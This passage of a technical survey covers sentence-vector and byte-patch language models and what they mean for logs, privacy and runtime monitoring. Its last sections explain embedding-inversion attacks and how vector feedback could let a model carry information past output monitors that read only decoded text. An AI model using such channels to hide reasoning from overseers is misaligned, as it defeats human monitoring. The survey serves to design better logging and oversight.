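On Flores, a translation test set, the score rose from 79.5 to 88.0, and on Gutenberg books it rose by 15.1 points. These scores are much higher than the averages over 200 languages because they cover only English. The retrained decoder's score also fell less as noise increased, so the fragility comes from the decoder as well as the vector.

Unlike a token, a sentence vector has no single text, because different decoders can produce different sentences from it. Standard and fine-tuned decoders are both in use. In *additional models*, alexmourachko uploaded a fine-tuned decoder to Meta's online repository next to the standard one. The better scores also show that some of the lost wording was still in the vectors, or at least that a better decoder could guess it. A poor reading today may therefore be a poor guide to what a future decoder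 could recover from a stored vector.

### Limits of a space made for translation

Barrault and colleagues attribute many of the model's weaknesses to SONAR, which its developers trained on fairly short sentences for translation. That training places sentences with nearly the same meaning close together, but it doesn't control the relative positions of sentences that are only loosely related. Successive sentences in a text usually are, so a model that predicts one from another has to rely on those uncontrolled positions. Links, code and numbers were also rare in the translation data. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with code and mathematics added to its training.

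The sentence may be the wrong unit. Barrault and colleagues note that a sentence of more than 120 characters can contain several ideas, and that splitting it does not necessarily separate them. Most sentences also occur only once, even in a very large collection of text, while common tokens occur millions of times, so learning which sentence is likely to come next is much harder than learning which token is.

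Continuous vectors cause a further difficulty because diffusion suits data that vary smoothly, such as images, while sentences are separate points in SONAR's space with gaps between them. Diffusion training also lacks the direct contrast between right and wrong candidates that a token model gets from its vocabulary, which the team considers important for multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics. The quantized models have this contrast, at least in the version that assigns probabilities to codebook entries, but SONAR's vectors compress poorly into codebooks.

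The diffusion models also give no explicit probability for the sentence they produce. A token model's probabilities show where one token was nearly certain and where another was almost as likely. According to Barrault and colleagues, the main drawback of lacking explicit sentence probabilities is that the diffusion models cannot be used to score several candidate sentences and search for the best sequence.

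Training the encoder together with the main network might reduce many of these problems, since the encoder's vectors would then suit prediction as well as translation. The team chose a frozen encoder partly because joint training is difficult and might produce vectors that are no longer similar for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Joint training would also require multilingual text and speech throughout, whereas the frozen encoder let the team train on English alone.

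## Later sentence-level models with frozen and jointly trained encoders

The Large Concept Model predicts vectors in SONAR's embedding space, which exists independently of the model. Duquenne and colleagues published SONAR's encoders and decoders, so anyone who obtains a vector can turn it into text without access to the language model that predicted it. Several later models learn their vectors together with the rest of the network. Outsiders have no ready-made decoder for these vectors, and in some designs even the model has no component that turns a single vector back into text. For checking a model, this difference matters more than whether a vector covers a whole sentence or a few words.

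### Scoring a vector by the text it produces

Dragunov and colleagues kept SONAR's vectors but changed how the main network learns to predict them. Their SONAR-LLM, from August 2025, is a transformer that takes in one SONAR vector per sentence and outputs one vector for the next sentence, without diffusion or codebooks. During training, the frozen SONAR decoder receives the predicted vector and has to write the sentence that really came next. The loss is

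L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(sₜ,ᵢ | êₜ, sₜ,₍<ᵢ₎)

where êₜ is the predicted vector for sentence t, sₜ,ᵢ is the sentence's i-th token, sₜ,₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the true tokens before it, and p is the probability that the decoder gives. Training passes the error back through the decoder to the main network and leaves the decoder's weights as they are.

SONAR-LLM is trained with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss used for token models, which removes the incentive to predict an average. In the example of Tom at the door, regression favours the midpoint between the two continuations, regardless of what text the decoder produces from it. SONAR-LLM's loss is low only if the decoder gives high probability to the words of real continuations. If there is a point from which the decoder gives each continuation about half the probability, training favours that point, and the decoder selects one continuation as it generates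 the text.

The team trained models at five sizes on simple children's stories, with three runs per size. The sizes, from 39 million to 900 million parameters, refer to the matching token models. The vector models have fewer trainable parameters, with about 700 million in the largest SONAR-LLM. GPT-4o then graded 512 stories.

| Largest model of each kind | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
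|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Two-tower diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

SONAR-LLM closed about 60% of the gap between the diffusion and token models in grammar and coherence, but very little of it in creativity. When the models had to write only the third sentence of a story, SONAR-LLM and the token model both scored 39.4 on word overlap with the original. SONAR-LLM therefore falls behind mainly over longer stretches. In one of the published stories, a girl puts a cake in the oven and later takes it "out of the house". The sentence is fluent and only the noun is wrong, though a small token model could make the same mistake.

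At 1.3 billion parameters and trained on textbooks, Wikipedia and news, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 for word overlap on XSum summaries, compared with 20.2 for the token model and 12.0 for the diffusion model. The gap to the token model was wider on CNN DailyMail, where good summaries copy more of the article: SONAR-LLM scored 15.5 and the token model 19.3.

Dragunov and colleagues also calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model once a text exceeds about 4,096 tokens. They assume 60 tokens per sentence, whereas Barrault and colleagues assumed 10 to 20 for the Large Concept Model. With sentences that short, the main network would take several times as many steps, and a text would have to be longer before SONAR-LLM saved computation.

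The loss compares only texts, so nothing in training requires a predicted vector to lie near the one that SONAR's encoder would produce for the same sentence. Anyone can decode the prediction with the public decoder, because the main network was trained to work with it. But a program that supervises the model by looking up the nearest known sentence in SONAR's space might get a poor match, even for a vector that decodes well.

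The team also tried training the decoder along with the main network. The model then has its own decoder, and the published one may decode its vectors incorrectly. Joint training cut cross-entropy by more than 10% and nearly doubled accuracy in retrieving exact numbers, but it did not measurably improve summaries. Keeping the published decoder seems to sacrifice little quality on ordinary prose, but it greatly reduces accuracy on numbers and probably on code.

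### More languages, and video

Meta has meanwhile rebuilt the public sentence-vector space. *Omnilingual SONAR*, by Janeiro and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to place a sentence closer to its translation than to other sentences, including artificial ones that resemble the translation but differ in meaning. The team first built a space for 200 languages this way, then extended it to more than 4,200 language varieties in text and 177 languages in speech by training further encoders to reproduce its vectors.

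Janeiro and colleagues then trained a language model called Spectrum on English text only, with the new vectors as its input. It correctly answered 61% of the questions in XBelebele, a multilingual reading test, which they report as a 16% improvement over Llama 3.2 3B. As with the Large Concept Model, the frozen encoder lets Spectrum handle other languages.

The same approach works for pictures. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, started from an existing vision encoder and trained it to place a video where SONAR places the video's caption:

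L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(Vᵢ) − g(Tᵢ)‖²

Here Vᵢ is an image or video, Tᵢ its caption, f the vision encoder and g the frozen SONAR text encoder. The training data were 12 million captioned images, 2 million videos with synthetic captions and 200,000 videos with human-checked captions.

SONAR's text decoder could then caption videos from their vectors. On PE-Video, a collection with detailed captions, the new version of SONAR scored 39.0 BLEU, while the best of six vision-language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored 30.0. It did much worse on VATEX, where captions are short, scoring 26.7 against 47.8. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on detailed captions.

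The Large Concept Model could also use the video vectors, although it had trained only on English text. Its summaries of long videos were much worse than those of the best vision-language models, but they were related to the videos. After further training on image and video tasks, it outscored two vision-language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in 61 of 62 languages. It still trailed in some skills, scoring 76.2% on illustrated science questions against 93.1% for the best competitor.

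In one of these experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave the Large Concept Model long videos in two forms, either as the original video vectors or as captions that SONAR had decoded from those vectors and encoded again. The summaries made from captions were worse for short, medium and long videos, and they deteriorated with length, while those made from the original vectors did not. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry visual detail that the captions lack. Decoding may also have added mistakes, and the test does not separate the two effects. Either way, an observer using the published decoder gets less than the model had to work with. The loss may be smaller for vectors made from sentences, which this experiment did not test.

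A public space also changes with each new version. The Large Concept Model was trained on the original SONAR vectors and cannot use the new ones, so Qiu and colleagues had to train a video encoder for each version. The two spaces differ in scale, with an average vector length for PE-Video captions of 0.264 in the old space and 1.69 in the new. With the new SONAR encoder, errors in matching translations among decoys fell from 15.27% to 6.14%. The new version probably recovers wording better too, but the paper's chart and text disagree about this. The chart shows BLEU scores for captions that SONAR encoded and decoded again, with 89, 99 and 83 on three collections for the new version and 81, 96 and 70 for the old. The text attributes the lower scores to the new version.

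### Sentence vectors learned from later words

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, reject a separate encoder. Their model, Thought Gestalt, reads and generates ordinary tokens, one sentence at a time. Within the current sentence, each token can draw on the tokens before it. Earlier sentences are available only as vectors in a memory that holds up to 40. When a sentence ends, the model takes the end marker's state from the seventh of its 12 layers, multiplies it by a learned matrix and stores the result in the memory.

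The model is trained only to predict the next token. If a badly formed vector for sentence 3 makes a word in sentence 8 harder to predict, the error flows back through the memory and adjusts the weights that produced the vector. In models trained on 30 million tokens, cutting this feedback path raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) from 29.8 to 35.0.

The main comparison used about 85 million parameters and up to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, a tiny amount by current standards. Thought Gestalt reached a perplexity of 23.2, against 24.0 for a GPT-2 model trained on the same text. Adding markers for sentence starts and ends lowered GPT-2's perplexity to 23.7, so the vectors account for at most 0.5 of the 0.8-point lead. Sentences were a sensible choice of unit, since versions that stored a vector every 25, 50 or 75 tokens did worse, with perplexities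 between 24.2 and 24.7.

Another test gave the models "The son of Michael is John" and had them complete "The father of John is". Thought Gestalt improved faster than GPT-2 as the training data grew, but at 50 million tokens it still gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. When the prompt repeated the original statement, GPT-2 gave the right answer a higher probability than Thought Gestalt did. GPT-2 had access to the exact words, while Thought Gestalt had only a compressed vector.

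An investigator with the Thought Gestalt model and a log of its tokens can recompute every vector in the model's memory, because each one is computed from tokens the model received or generated. Interpreting the vectors is harder, because the model is not trained to reconstruct sentences from them and so has no counterpart to SONAR's decoder.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a design between these two approaches in *Dynamic Semantic Compression for Efficient Latent-Space Inference in Large Language Models*. They first trained an encoder and decoder to reproduce 155 million sentences, using one vector for a sentence of fewer than 15 tokens, two for up to 30 and three for anything longer. They then attached both parts to an OPT language model of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained everything together on 6.4 million paragraphs. The language model takes in and outputs vectors,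 so only the encoder's input and the decoder's output are tokens, as in the Large Concept Model.

This model has its own decoder for its vectors. The joint stage trains the model to output the correct tokens and to predict where sentences and texts end. It no longer trains the model to reconstruct input sentences, so the model could get worse at recovering sentences from their vectors, which it learned to do in the first stage, without raising the loss.

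Li and colleagues report 48% lower perplexity than an earlier model with one vector per sentence. They also report 58% lower perplexity than token-level OPT models, while using 90% less memory. The comparison with OPT may not show that vectors lower perplexity, because the new model was trained on the collection that supplied the test paragraphs. If the OPT models were not, that alone could explain much of the difference.

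### From sentences to groups of tokens

Other jointly trained models have given up the sentence as a unit. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its name and the word "concept" from Meta's model, but its concepts are runs of about four tokens. The model's structure is closer to H-Net's. A 10-layer encoder processes the tokens, a cosine test much like H-Net's places boundaries between them, and the model averages each group into one vector. A wide 16-layer main network processes these vectors, and a 6-layer decoder predicts the next token.

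The preprint describes the boundaries as learned end to end, but in its design the language loss does not influence the final yes-or-no decision on each boundary. An experiment with a learned boundary predictor that the loss could influence shows why. The predictor first shortened texts of 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 groups, but the number later rose to about 4,300. Every merger hides some detail that would help predict the next token, so the loss favoured shorter groups. A fixed rule that cuts wherever neighbouring vectors differ by more than a threshold stayed near 2,000 groups.

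The groups do not always look like units of meaning. With a target of eight tokens per group, the model divided part of a remark about a coffee machine into "was fine, but a" and "bit boring". Both pieces are readable, but a person would be unlikely to split the text there.

The largest model in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* has 2.3 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Qu and colleagues compared it with a 1.3-billion-parameter token model trained on the same data and reported a lead of 2.69 points over 12 tests. However, the 12 scores in their table average 42.24 for the new model and 41.23 for the baseline, a lead of 1.0 point. On four of the tests, including MMLU, both models scored at about the level of guessing. Qu and colleagues state in the preprint that the two models used the same amount of computation at inference, but in the conference abstract they state that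 the new model used about 34% less, so the two statements cannot both be true of the same comparison.

The model predicted the first few tokens of a group better than a token model did, but it was sometimes worse in the middle. Scores fell slightly on two reading tests, and Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of fine detail inside groups.

The largest model of this type is NCP-ArchPreview, from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the largest Large Concept Model. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* builds on the design in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (February 2026). The developers split the 32 layers of Olmo 3 7B into an encoder and a decoder and put an 8-layer module between them. The module averages each group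 of four token states into one vector and predicts the next vector. The model adds this prediction to the token states that the decoder uses.

The predicted vector is a blend of entries from 32 small codebooks, weighted by probability:

ĉ = Σₙ πₙ · eₙ

where eₙ is entry n of a codebook and πₙ is the probability the module gives it. Each codebook supplies 128 of the vector's 4,096 values. Training includes the squared distance between ĉ and the true vector, so the module learns to predict an average, just as Meta's regression model did. Here the average does no obvious harm. The decoder still predicts ordinary tokens, so no part of the model has to turn the blend into a sentence.

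After the first stage of training, NCP-ArchPreview scored 2.45 points higher than Olmo 3 7B on average. After the second stage its lead was 0.59 points (57.57 against 56.98), and it averaged lower than Olmo on programming tests. NCP-ArchPreview also has about a quarter more layers than Olmo, so the developers' comparison with a token model of equal size is a fairer measure of what the design gains. Over the first 200 billion training tokens, NCP-ArchPreview came close to that model's loss but did not beat it, while using 85% as much arithmetic.

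### Better prediction or a shared meaning

Barrault and colleagues attributed many of the Large Concept Model's weaknesses to SONAR, a vector space designed for translation. Joint training removes that constraint, since the vectors can take whatever form helps to predict the text. The clearest sign that this matters is that Thought Gestalt's perplexity rose when later words could no longer shape earlier vectors, but that experiment did not use SONAR vectors. None of these comparisons is a direct test, which would train the same network twice on the same text, once with a frozen encoder and once with a jointly trained one.

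What joint training gives up is easier to state precisely. Suppose that a network uses a vector c only by multiplying it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A,

(W·A⁻¹)(A·c) = W·c

so a second network could store A·c in place of c, use W·A⁻¹ in place of W, and produce exactly the same text. The loss cannot tell the two apart. Real models have further parts that restrict the choice of A, but next-token prediction alone does not fix what each direction in the space stands for. Two training runs can therefore arrive at different codes for the same content. With a frozen SONAR decoder this freedom disappears, because a main network that output A·c would get the wrong sentence.

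None of the losses used for Thought Gestalt, Dynamic Large Concept Models or NCP-ArchPreview rewards similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning. Such similarity may still emerge, as it partly does in token models, but it isn't guaranteed. The Large Concept Model's frozen space let developers add video without retraining the model. With a jointly trained space, they would have to align a video encoder with each new model.

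Since December 2025, work on general language models has leaned towards joint training, with tokens as both input and output. Work on frozen embedding spaces continues, mainly at Meta and mainly for languages, speech and video. The two approaches have opposite strengths for supervision. Anyone can decode a SONAR-based model's vectors, but its main network never computes on the text in the log. Thought Gestalt and Dynamic Large Concept Models do compute on tokens, and their vectors can be recomputed from a token log, but no public decoder shows what those vectors contain.

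The results also slightly favour joint training for English text. Jointly trained models match or slightly beat token models in their developers' own comparisons, usually with more parameters or a small training set, while SONAR-LLM is still clearly behind token models in story writing. Frozen spaces do best in languages where token models have had little training data, such as Burmese, Tajik and Telugu. The video-trained Large Concept Model had some of its largest leads in these three languages.

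## What a log must hold

An investigator can use a log to establish exactly what a user sent and what the model answered (recovery), or to rerun the model's computation on the same units (replay), for example to find which internal states came before a harmful answer. A log of token numbers is enough for both, because the numbers can be decoded into the text and are also the network's input. With learned units, recovery and replay can require different records.

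A program can replay a run without repeating the random draws that produced the output, as long as the log holds that output in the units the model used. The program feeds the units back into a model with the same weights and recomputes the internal states. The results may still differ slightly because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

### Patch models

For the Byte Latent Transformer, a log of the raw bytes is enough for recovery if the software saves the bytes before another program trims spaces or replaces invalid sequences.

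For replay, an investigator must also know where each patch began. As with Bolmo, the simplest method is to save one extra bit per byte, which makes the log an eighth larger. This needs no extra computation, since the boundaries must exist before the main network can run. In training, Pagnoni and colleagues mark the boundaries while loading the text.

The alternative is to save what a program needs to find the boundaries again: the entropy model, the choice between the global and the monotonic rule, the threshold, and the context rule, which sets how much preceding text the entropy model receives and whether that context resets at each new line. An operator would rarely change these, so each log entry could give one version number for the whole set. The main model's name is not enough, because the same weights can run with a different threshold, as they did in Meta's benchmark tests.

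Saving the patch boundaries is safer than recomputing them later. If the entropy at some byte is very close to the threshold, a rounding difference between two machines could add or remove a boundary there. Under the global rule, the other boundaries would not change, because the entropy model takes only bytes as input. But the main network would compute different vectors for the affected patch, and these would influence everything after it.

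### Sentence-vector models

An operator of a Large Concept Model could log the source text, the vectors, the decoded text, or all three. The right choice is different for the model's input and its output.

For text that the model reads, the source text is enough if the log also identifies the encoder and the sentence splitter. The frozen SONAR encoder always gives the same vector for the same sentence. The splitter that Barrault and colleagues use estimates how likely a sentence is to end at each point and cuts where the estimate passes a threshold. A different threshold or length limit would split the same paragraph into different sentences and so produce different vectors.

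For text that the model writes, a log must hold more than the decoded text. The main network continues from its predicted vector, and re-encoding the decoded sentence generally gives a different vector. A log with only the user's text and the model's answer therefore allows an exact replay only up to the first predicted sentence.

The operator could instead save everything needed to generate the predicted vector again, but saving the vector itself is simpler. For the diffusion models, regenerating it requires the random starting noise, any noise added along the way, the number of steps, the guidance strength and several scaling factors. The starting noise is 1,024 numbers, as many as the vector contains. A short seed can replace it, but only while someone can still run the same random-number software.

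To show what the user read, the log has to include the decoded text or identify the decoder, its language and its settings alongside the vector, because the same vector can be worded differently depending on the decoder.

| What the log keeps | What the user sent | What the user read | Replay of the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text and decoded text | Exact | Exact | Up to the first predicted sentence |
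| Vectors only | Approximate | Exact only with the same decoder and settings | Yes |
| Source text, decoded text and predicted vectors | Exact | Exact | Yes, with the same splitter and encoder |

Some sentence-level models need less information in their logs. Thought Gestalt computes its vectors from tokens, so a token log is enough. Barrault and colleagues describe an earlier model, SentenceVAE, whose input and output vectors belong to different spaces, so it has to decode each predicted sentence into text and encode that text again before it can continue. A text log is therefore enough to replay it if the encoder is available.

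A Large Concept Model could work the same way, but Meta's round-trip tests do not show how well it would write if it continued from re-encoded vectors.

### Storage for one sentence

An English sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bytes as text. Its SONAR vector has 1,024 numbers, and at 32 bits (4 bytes) each they take

1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bytes

or about 41 times as much as the text. The quantized version replaces the vector with 64 codes, one from each codebook. A codebook has 8,192 entries, which is 2¹³, so each code takes 13 bits:

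64 × 13 = 832 bits = 104 bytes

| Record of the sentence | Size in bytes | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | Exact |
| Text with one boundary bit per byte | 113 | Exact |
| Llama 3 token numbers, 17 bits each | about 49 | Exact |
| SONAR vector, 32-bit numbers | 4,096 | Approximate |
| SONAR vector, 16-bit numbers | 2,048 | Approximate |
| 64 codes | 104 | About 70% of the vector's auto-encoding BLEU |

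The codes take slightly more space than the sentence and preserve its wording less well than the full vector, so they are a poor way to archive text. But they are useful for replaying a quantized model, because 104 bytes record each of its predictions exactly.

Barrault and colleagues stored the sentence vectors for Meta's training data as 16-bit numbers next to the matching text, and needed 15 to 20 terabytes for each terabyte of text. Their average sentence had 88 characters, which would make the ratio about 23 before compression. They put the total at 889 terabytes of raw text, which must be a mistake, since 310 billion sentences of that length come to only about 27 terabytes.

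The developers stored the vectors because computing them is slow and training uses the same data repeatedly. One GPU (the type of chip that runs these models) encodes 300 to 400 sentences per second, whereas a program can load more than 20,000 stored vectors per second. At those rates, a million sentences would take 42 to 56 minutes to encode and less than a minute to load. Operators rarely reopen most of a log, so they can leave out the input vectors and recompute them if an investigation requires it.

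Only the predicted vectors then need storing. Suppose a user sends 50 sentences of 100 characters each and the model answers with 10 more. The text takes 6,000 bytes and the 10 predicted vectors take 40,960. A million such conversations would fill about 47 gigabytes, compared with 6 for the text alone and 252 for the text with every vector. A complete record is therefore nearly eight times as large as a text log, but storing it is hardly an obstacle.

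### Why vectors cannot replace the text

Suppose a customer writes "Please move the deposit to account 40718832 before Friday" and the bank's log keeps only the sentence's vector. Months later, an investigator decodes it and gets "Please transfer the deposit to account 40718382 by Friday." The new verb is harmless, but two digits are swapped, so the account number is now somebody else's.

This example is invented, but *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, an online post, describes real ones. When a paragraph containing the numbers 1024 and 1536 was encoded and decoded, SONAR kept both numbers and changed only some wording. Another model, T5 Bottleneck, turned them into 1025 and 536. SONAR made a more serious mistake in a different paragraph, swapping the languages in "one can embed in French and decode in English".

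An investigator can test a decoded sentence by encoding it again. If the new vector differs from the stored one by more than rounding error, the text is wrong, but the investigator cannot tell from the difference which word or digit to correct. Testing a sentence the investigator already suspects the customer wrote is easier, because a match would be strong evidence that the customer wrote it.

If the investigator knew the whole sentence except the eight-digit account number, a program could try all 100 million possibilities. This would take one GPU about three to four days at Meta's encoding speed, and the search would fail if the investigator had any other word wrong. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes) could also be used to check a suspected text, and it takes only 32 bytes.

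When the model writes a sentence, it first predicts a vector, which the decoder then turns into text. There is no earlier wording to recover.

### Recovering private text from vectors

Vectors are not anonymous, so an operator cannot rely on deleting the text and keeping the vectors to protect users' privacy. Much of the evidence comes from text embeddings, vectors that companies compute mainly to search documents by meaning. Unlike SONAR, most embedding systems have no decoder, so an attacker has to build one to recover the text. This attack is called embedding inversion.

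Researchers had recovered keywords and unordered sets of words from embeddings by 2020, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered whole texts with a method called vec2text. One network writes a first draft from the original vector. The method then encodes the draft, and a second network uses the difference between the draft's vector and the original to improve the text. This repeats until the draft's vector stops getting closer to the original.

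Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that vec2text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Exact recovery is much less common for longer texts. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* gives rates of 60% at 32 tokens and 8% at 128 for an OpenAI embedding model of the time.

Elaasar and Lopes applied the method to newer embeddings in November 2026. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, and ignored differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces when counting exact matches.

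| Encoder | Numbers per vector | Exact matches, health-related prompts | Exact matches, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related prompts were questions and instructions, not medical records, and many followed familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to recover. Code snippets had the lowest recovery rates. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered, so the results do not show how safe an account number would be.

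These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but that does not mean newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed one draft at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues tried up to 50 rounds and compared several drafts. The attack also needed fairly little computing power, as training both networks against OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five GPUs.

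Some newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. In Zero2Text, an existing language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the target encoder to see which ones fit. All the attacks the paper reviews require either access to the encoder or leaked texts with their vectors.

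Anyone can decode SONAR vectors without such an attack, because Meta has published the decoder. Vectors from a jointly trained model are somewhat better protected if the developer keeps the encoder private, but leaked examples could remove that protection.

One proposed defence is to add random noise to the vectors before storing them. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains a network to remove this noise before another network reconstructs the text. Noise also prevents an investigator from replaying the computation from the exact vectors, which is one purpose of the log. Encryption avoids this problem because the operator can reverse it exactly. Operators should apply the same access limits and deletion dates to stored vectors as to the text. If a user asks for a conversation to be erased, deleting only the text leaves much of it recoverable from the vectors.

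### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The duty does not cover every language model. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

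The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in these areas, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

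Article 12 concerns events. It does not mention internal states or set a general requirement to keep the full text of inputs and outputs. The only detailed list applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. *Record-keeping*, an online guide to the duty, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

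In practice, logs usually contain inputs, outputs, times, the model version, errors and any calls to other software, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026). The paper argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work because they don't record how people and the system share tasks and correct mistakes. It does not list vectors among the missing records.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of the details. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the "logging of events in AI systems", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute. A separate European standard on logging is in preparation. Neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

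The operator of a patch model could probably comply with Article 12, as worded, by logging text, times and versions, without saving patch boundaries. The operator of a Large Concept Model could probably do the same without saving the predicted vectors, although nobody could then fully replay what the model computed. A log of vectors alone would be harder to defend, because the people who have to identify risks could not be sure what the user had said or what the system had output.

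## Monitoring a running model

The models described so far all take in text and output text, so the most common safeguards still work while they run. An input filter can check a user's message before the encoder processes it, and an output filter can check the answer before the user gets it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written at the research group Aether, mentions Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which monitor a model's output stream for misuse. An output filter works the same way whether the text came from tokens, patches or sentence vectors. It also works for agents that act by running commands, because a command must be text before other software can run it.

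For patch models, little else changes. The output arrives byte by byte, and a token-based filter can run its own tokenizer on the text so far. If that text ends partway through a multi-byte character, the filter has to wait for the missing bytes. Checks based on the model's probabilities also still work, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bytes. For example, a string of three bytes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68.

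### Whole sentences without word probabilities

Sentence vectors change monitoring more than byte patches do. The main network determines the content of a whole sentence, as one vector, before the decoder writes the first word. Software can therefore hold back each sentence until a filter has checked all of it. This adds a short delay, but the user never sees half of a harmful sentence.

This works only if the operator decodes each vector as soon as the model predicts it. The Large Concept Model can continue without the text, so an operator could let it generate the vectors for a whole document and decode them afterwards. The monitor would then have nothing to read until the run was over.

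Monitors can also use token probabilities to flag text the model was unsure of, such as a number. The diffusion versions of the Large Concept Model give no explicit probability for a sentence, so Barrault and colleagues had to devise other measures to evaluate them. SONAR's decoder does give a probability for each token it writes, but a monitor could easily misread it. Suppose the context leaves open whether a dose is 5 mg or 50 mg. Random noise leads the diffusion process to a vector for "Take 50 mg daily.", and the decoder then gives "50" a probability of 99%. That figure measures how clearly the vector specifies the word and doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the choice of vector.

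A monitor could estimate this uncertainty by generating the same sentence 20 times with different noise and counting how often the dose changes. In the two-tower design, the context network would run only once, but the denoising network would take 800 steps instead of 40. That may be practical for a few critical sentences, but hardly for all of them.

SONAR-LLM avoids this problem because its training scores each vector by the probability the decoder gives to the real next words. A low probability for a word can therefore reflect uncertainty about the content, as it does in a token model.

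With either model, the monitor reads text that a decoder produces from the vector. The decoder may turn an unusual vector into an ordinary sentence, hiding the states a monitor most needs to notice. Encoding the sentence again and comparing the result with the original vector would reveal some of these cases.

### What the next step receives

How much a misleading rendering matters depends on whether the model continues from the vector or from the text. Let F be the main network, E the encoder and D the decoder. The model predicts a vector vₜ for sentence t, and the decoder turns it into the text sₜ = D(vₜ). A model with vector feedback computes its next prediction as

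vₜ₊₁ = F(v₁, …, vₜ)

whereas a model that re-encodes its text computes

vₜ₊₁ = F(E(s₁), …, E(sₜ))

With re-encoding, the program discards the vector vₜ once the decoder has written the sentence, so any information in vₜ that did not reach the text is lost. Apart from the fresh random numbers that some models draw at each step, later steps can depend only on text that a monitor could have read. With vector feedback, two different vectors can decode to the same sentence and still lead to different continuations, and a monitor cannot tell from the text which vector the model is using.

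Suppose a predicted vector represents a dose of 25 mg but the decoder writes "52 mg". With vector feedback, the main network may then calculate a weekly total of 175 mg, which doesn't follow from the dose in the transcript. With re-encoding, the main network continues from 52 mg. The answer is still wrong, but the monitor can read the same sentence that the main network used.

Even when stored as 16-bit values, a sentence vector also has about 40 times as much room as the sentence's token numbers. This is an upper limit on what the vector could hold, not evidence that a model hides information there. The Large Concept Model's main training does little to encourage hiding information, because the target is always the vector of the real next sentence and the context always consists of vectors made from real text. Storing extra information for later sentences therefore doesn't improve the model's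 training results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the finished answer could change this, because it would reward a vector that helped with later sentences even if its text omitted the useful part.

Patch models re-encode their output by design, because the encoder computes each patch vector from the bytes already written. Token models are similar in that they take the ID of the token they just generated as input.

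*SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds sentence-level models by attaching a small encoder and decoder to the two ends of existing OPT language models. It splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so a unit is often only a clause. The encoder adds up the vectors of a unit's tokens and normalises the sum. The OPT model receives the result in place of token embeddings and passes its output vector to the decoder.

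An and colleagues do not write out the generation loop, but their training method explains why the model has to decode its output and re-encode it. Training compares the output only with the correct tokens and the correct stopping point, so the output vector for a clause need not match the encoder's vector for that clause.

The encoder and decoder can also introduce errors. Given the numbers from one to ten in words, the largest version swapped "seven" and "eight", and the smallest ended the list with "night". If this happens during generation, the monitor still reads the same wrong words that the model continues from.

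Dragunov and colleagues do not specify what SONAR-LLM receives as input after each sentence, but the published generation code shows it. At each step, the program adds random noise to the main network's final state, converts the result into a SONAR vector and decodes it into text. It then encodes that text and adds the resulting vector to the history instead of the predicted one. This suits a model whose training inputs were always encodings of real sentences.

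The Large Concept Model's design implies that its output vectors are fed back to it as input, since an operator can decode the same vectors into another language without running the main network again.

| Model | What the main network receives after writing | Can information bypass the text? |
|---|---|---|
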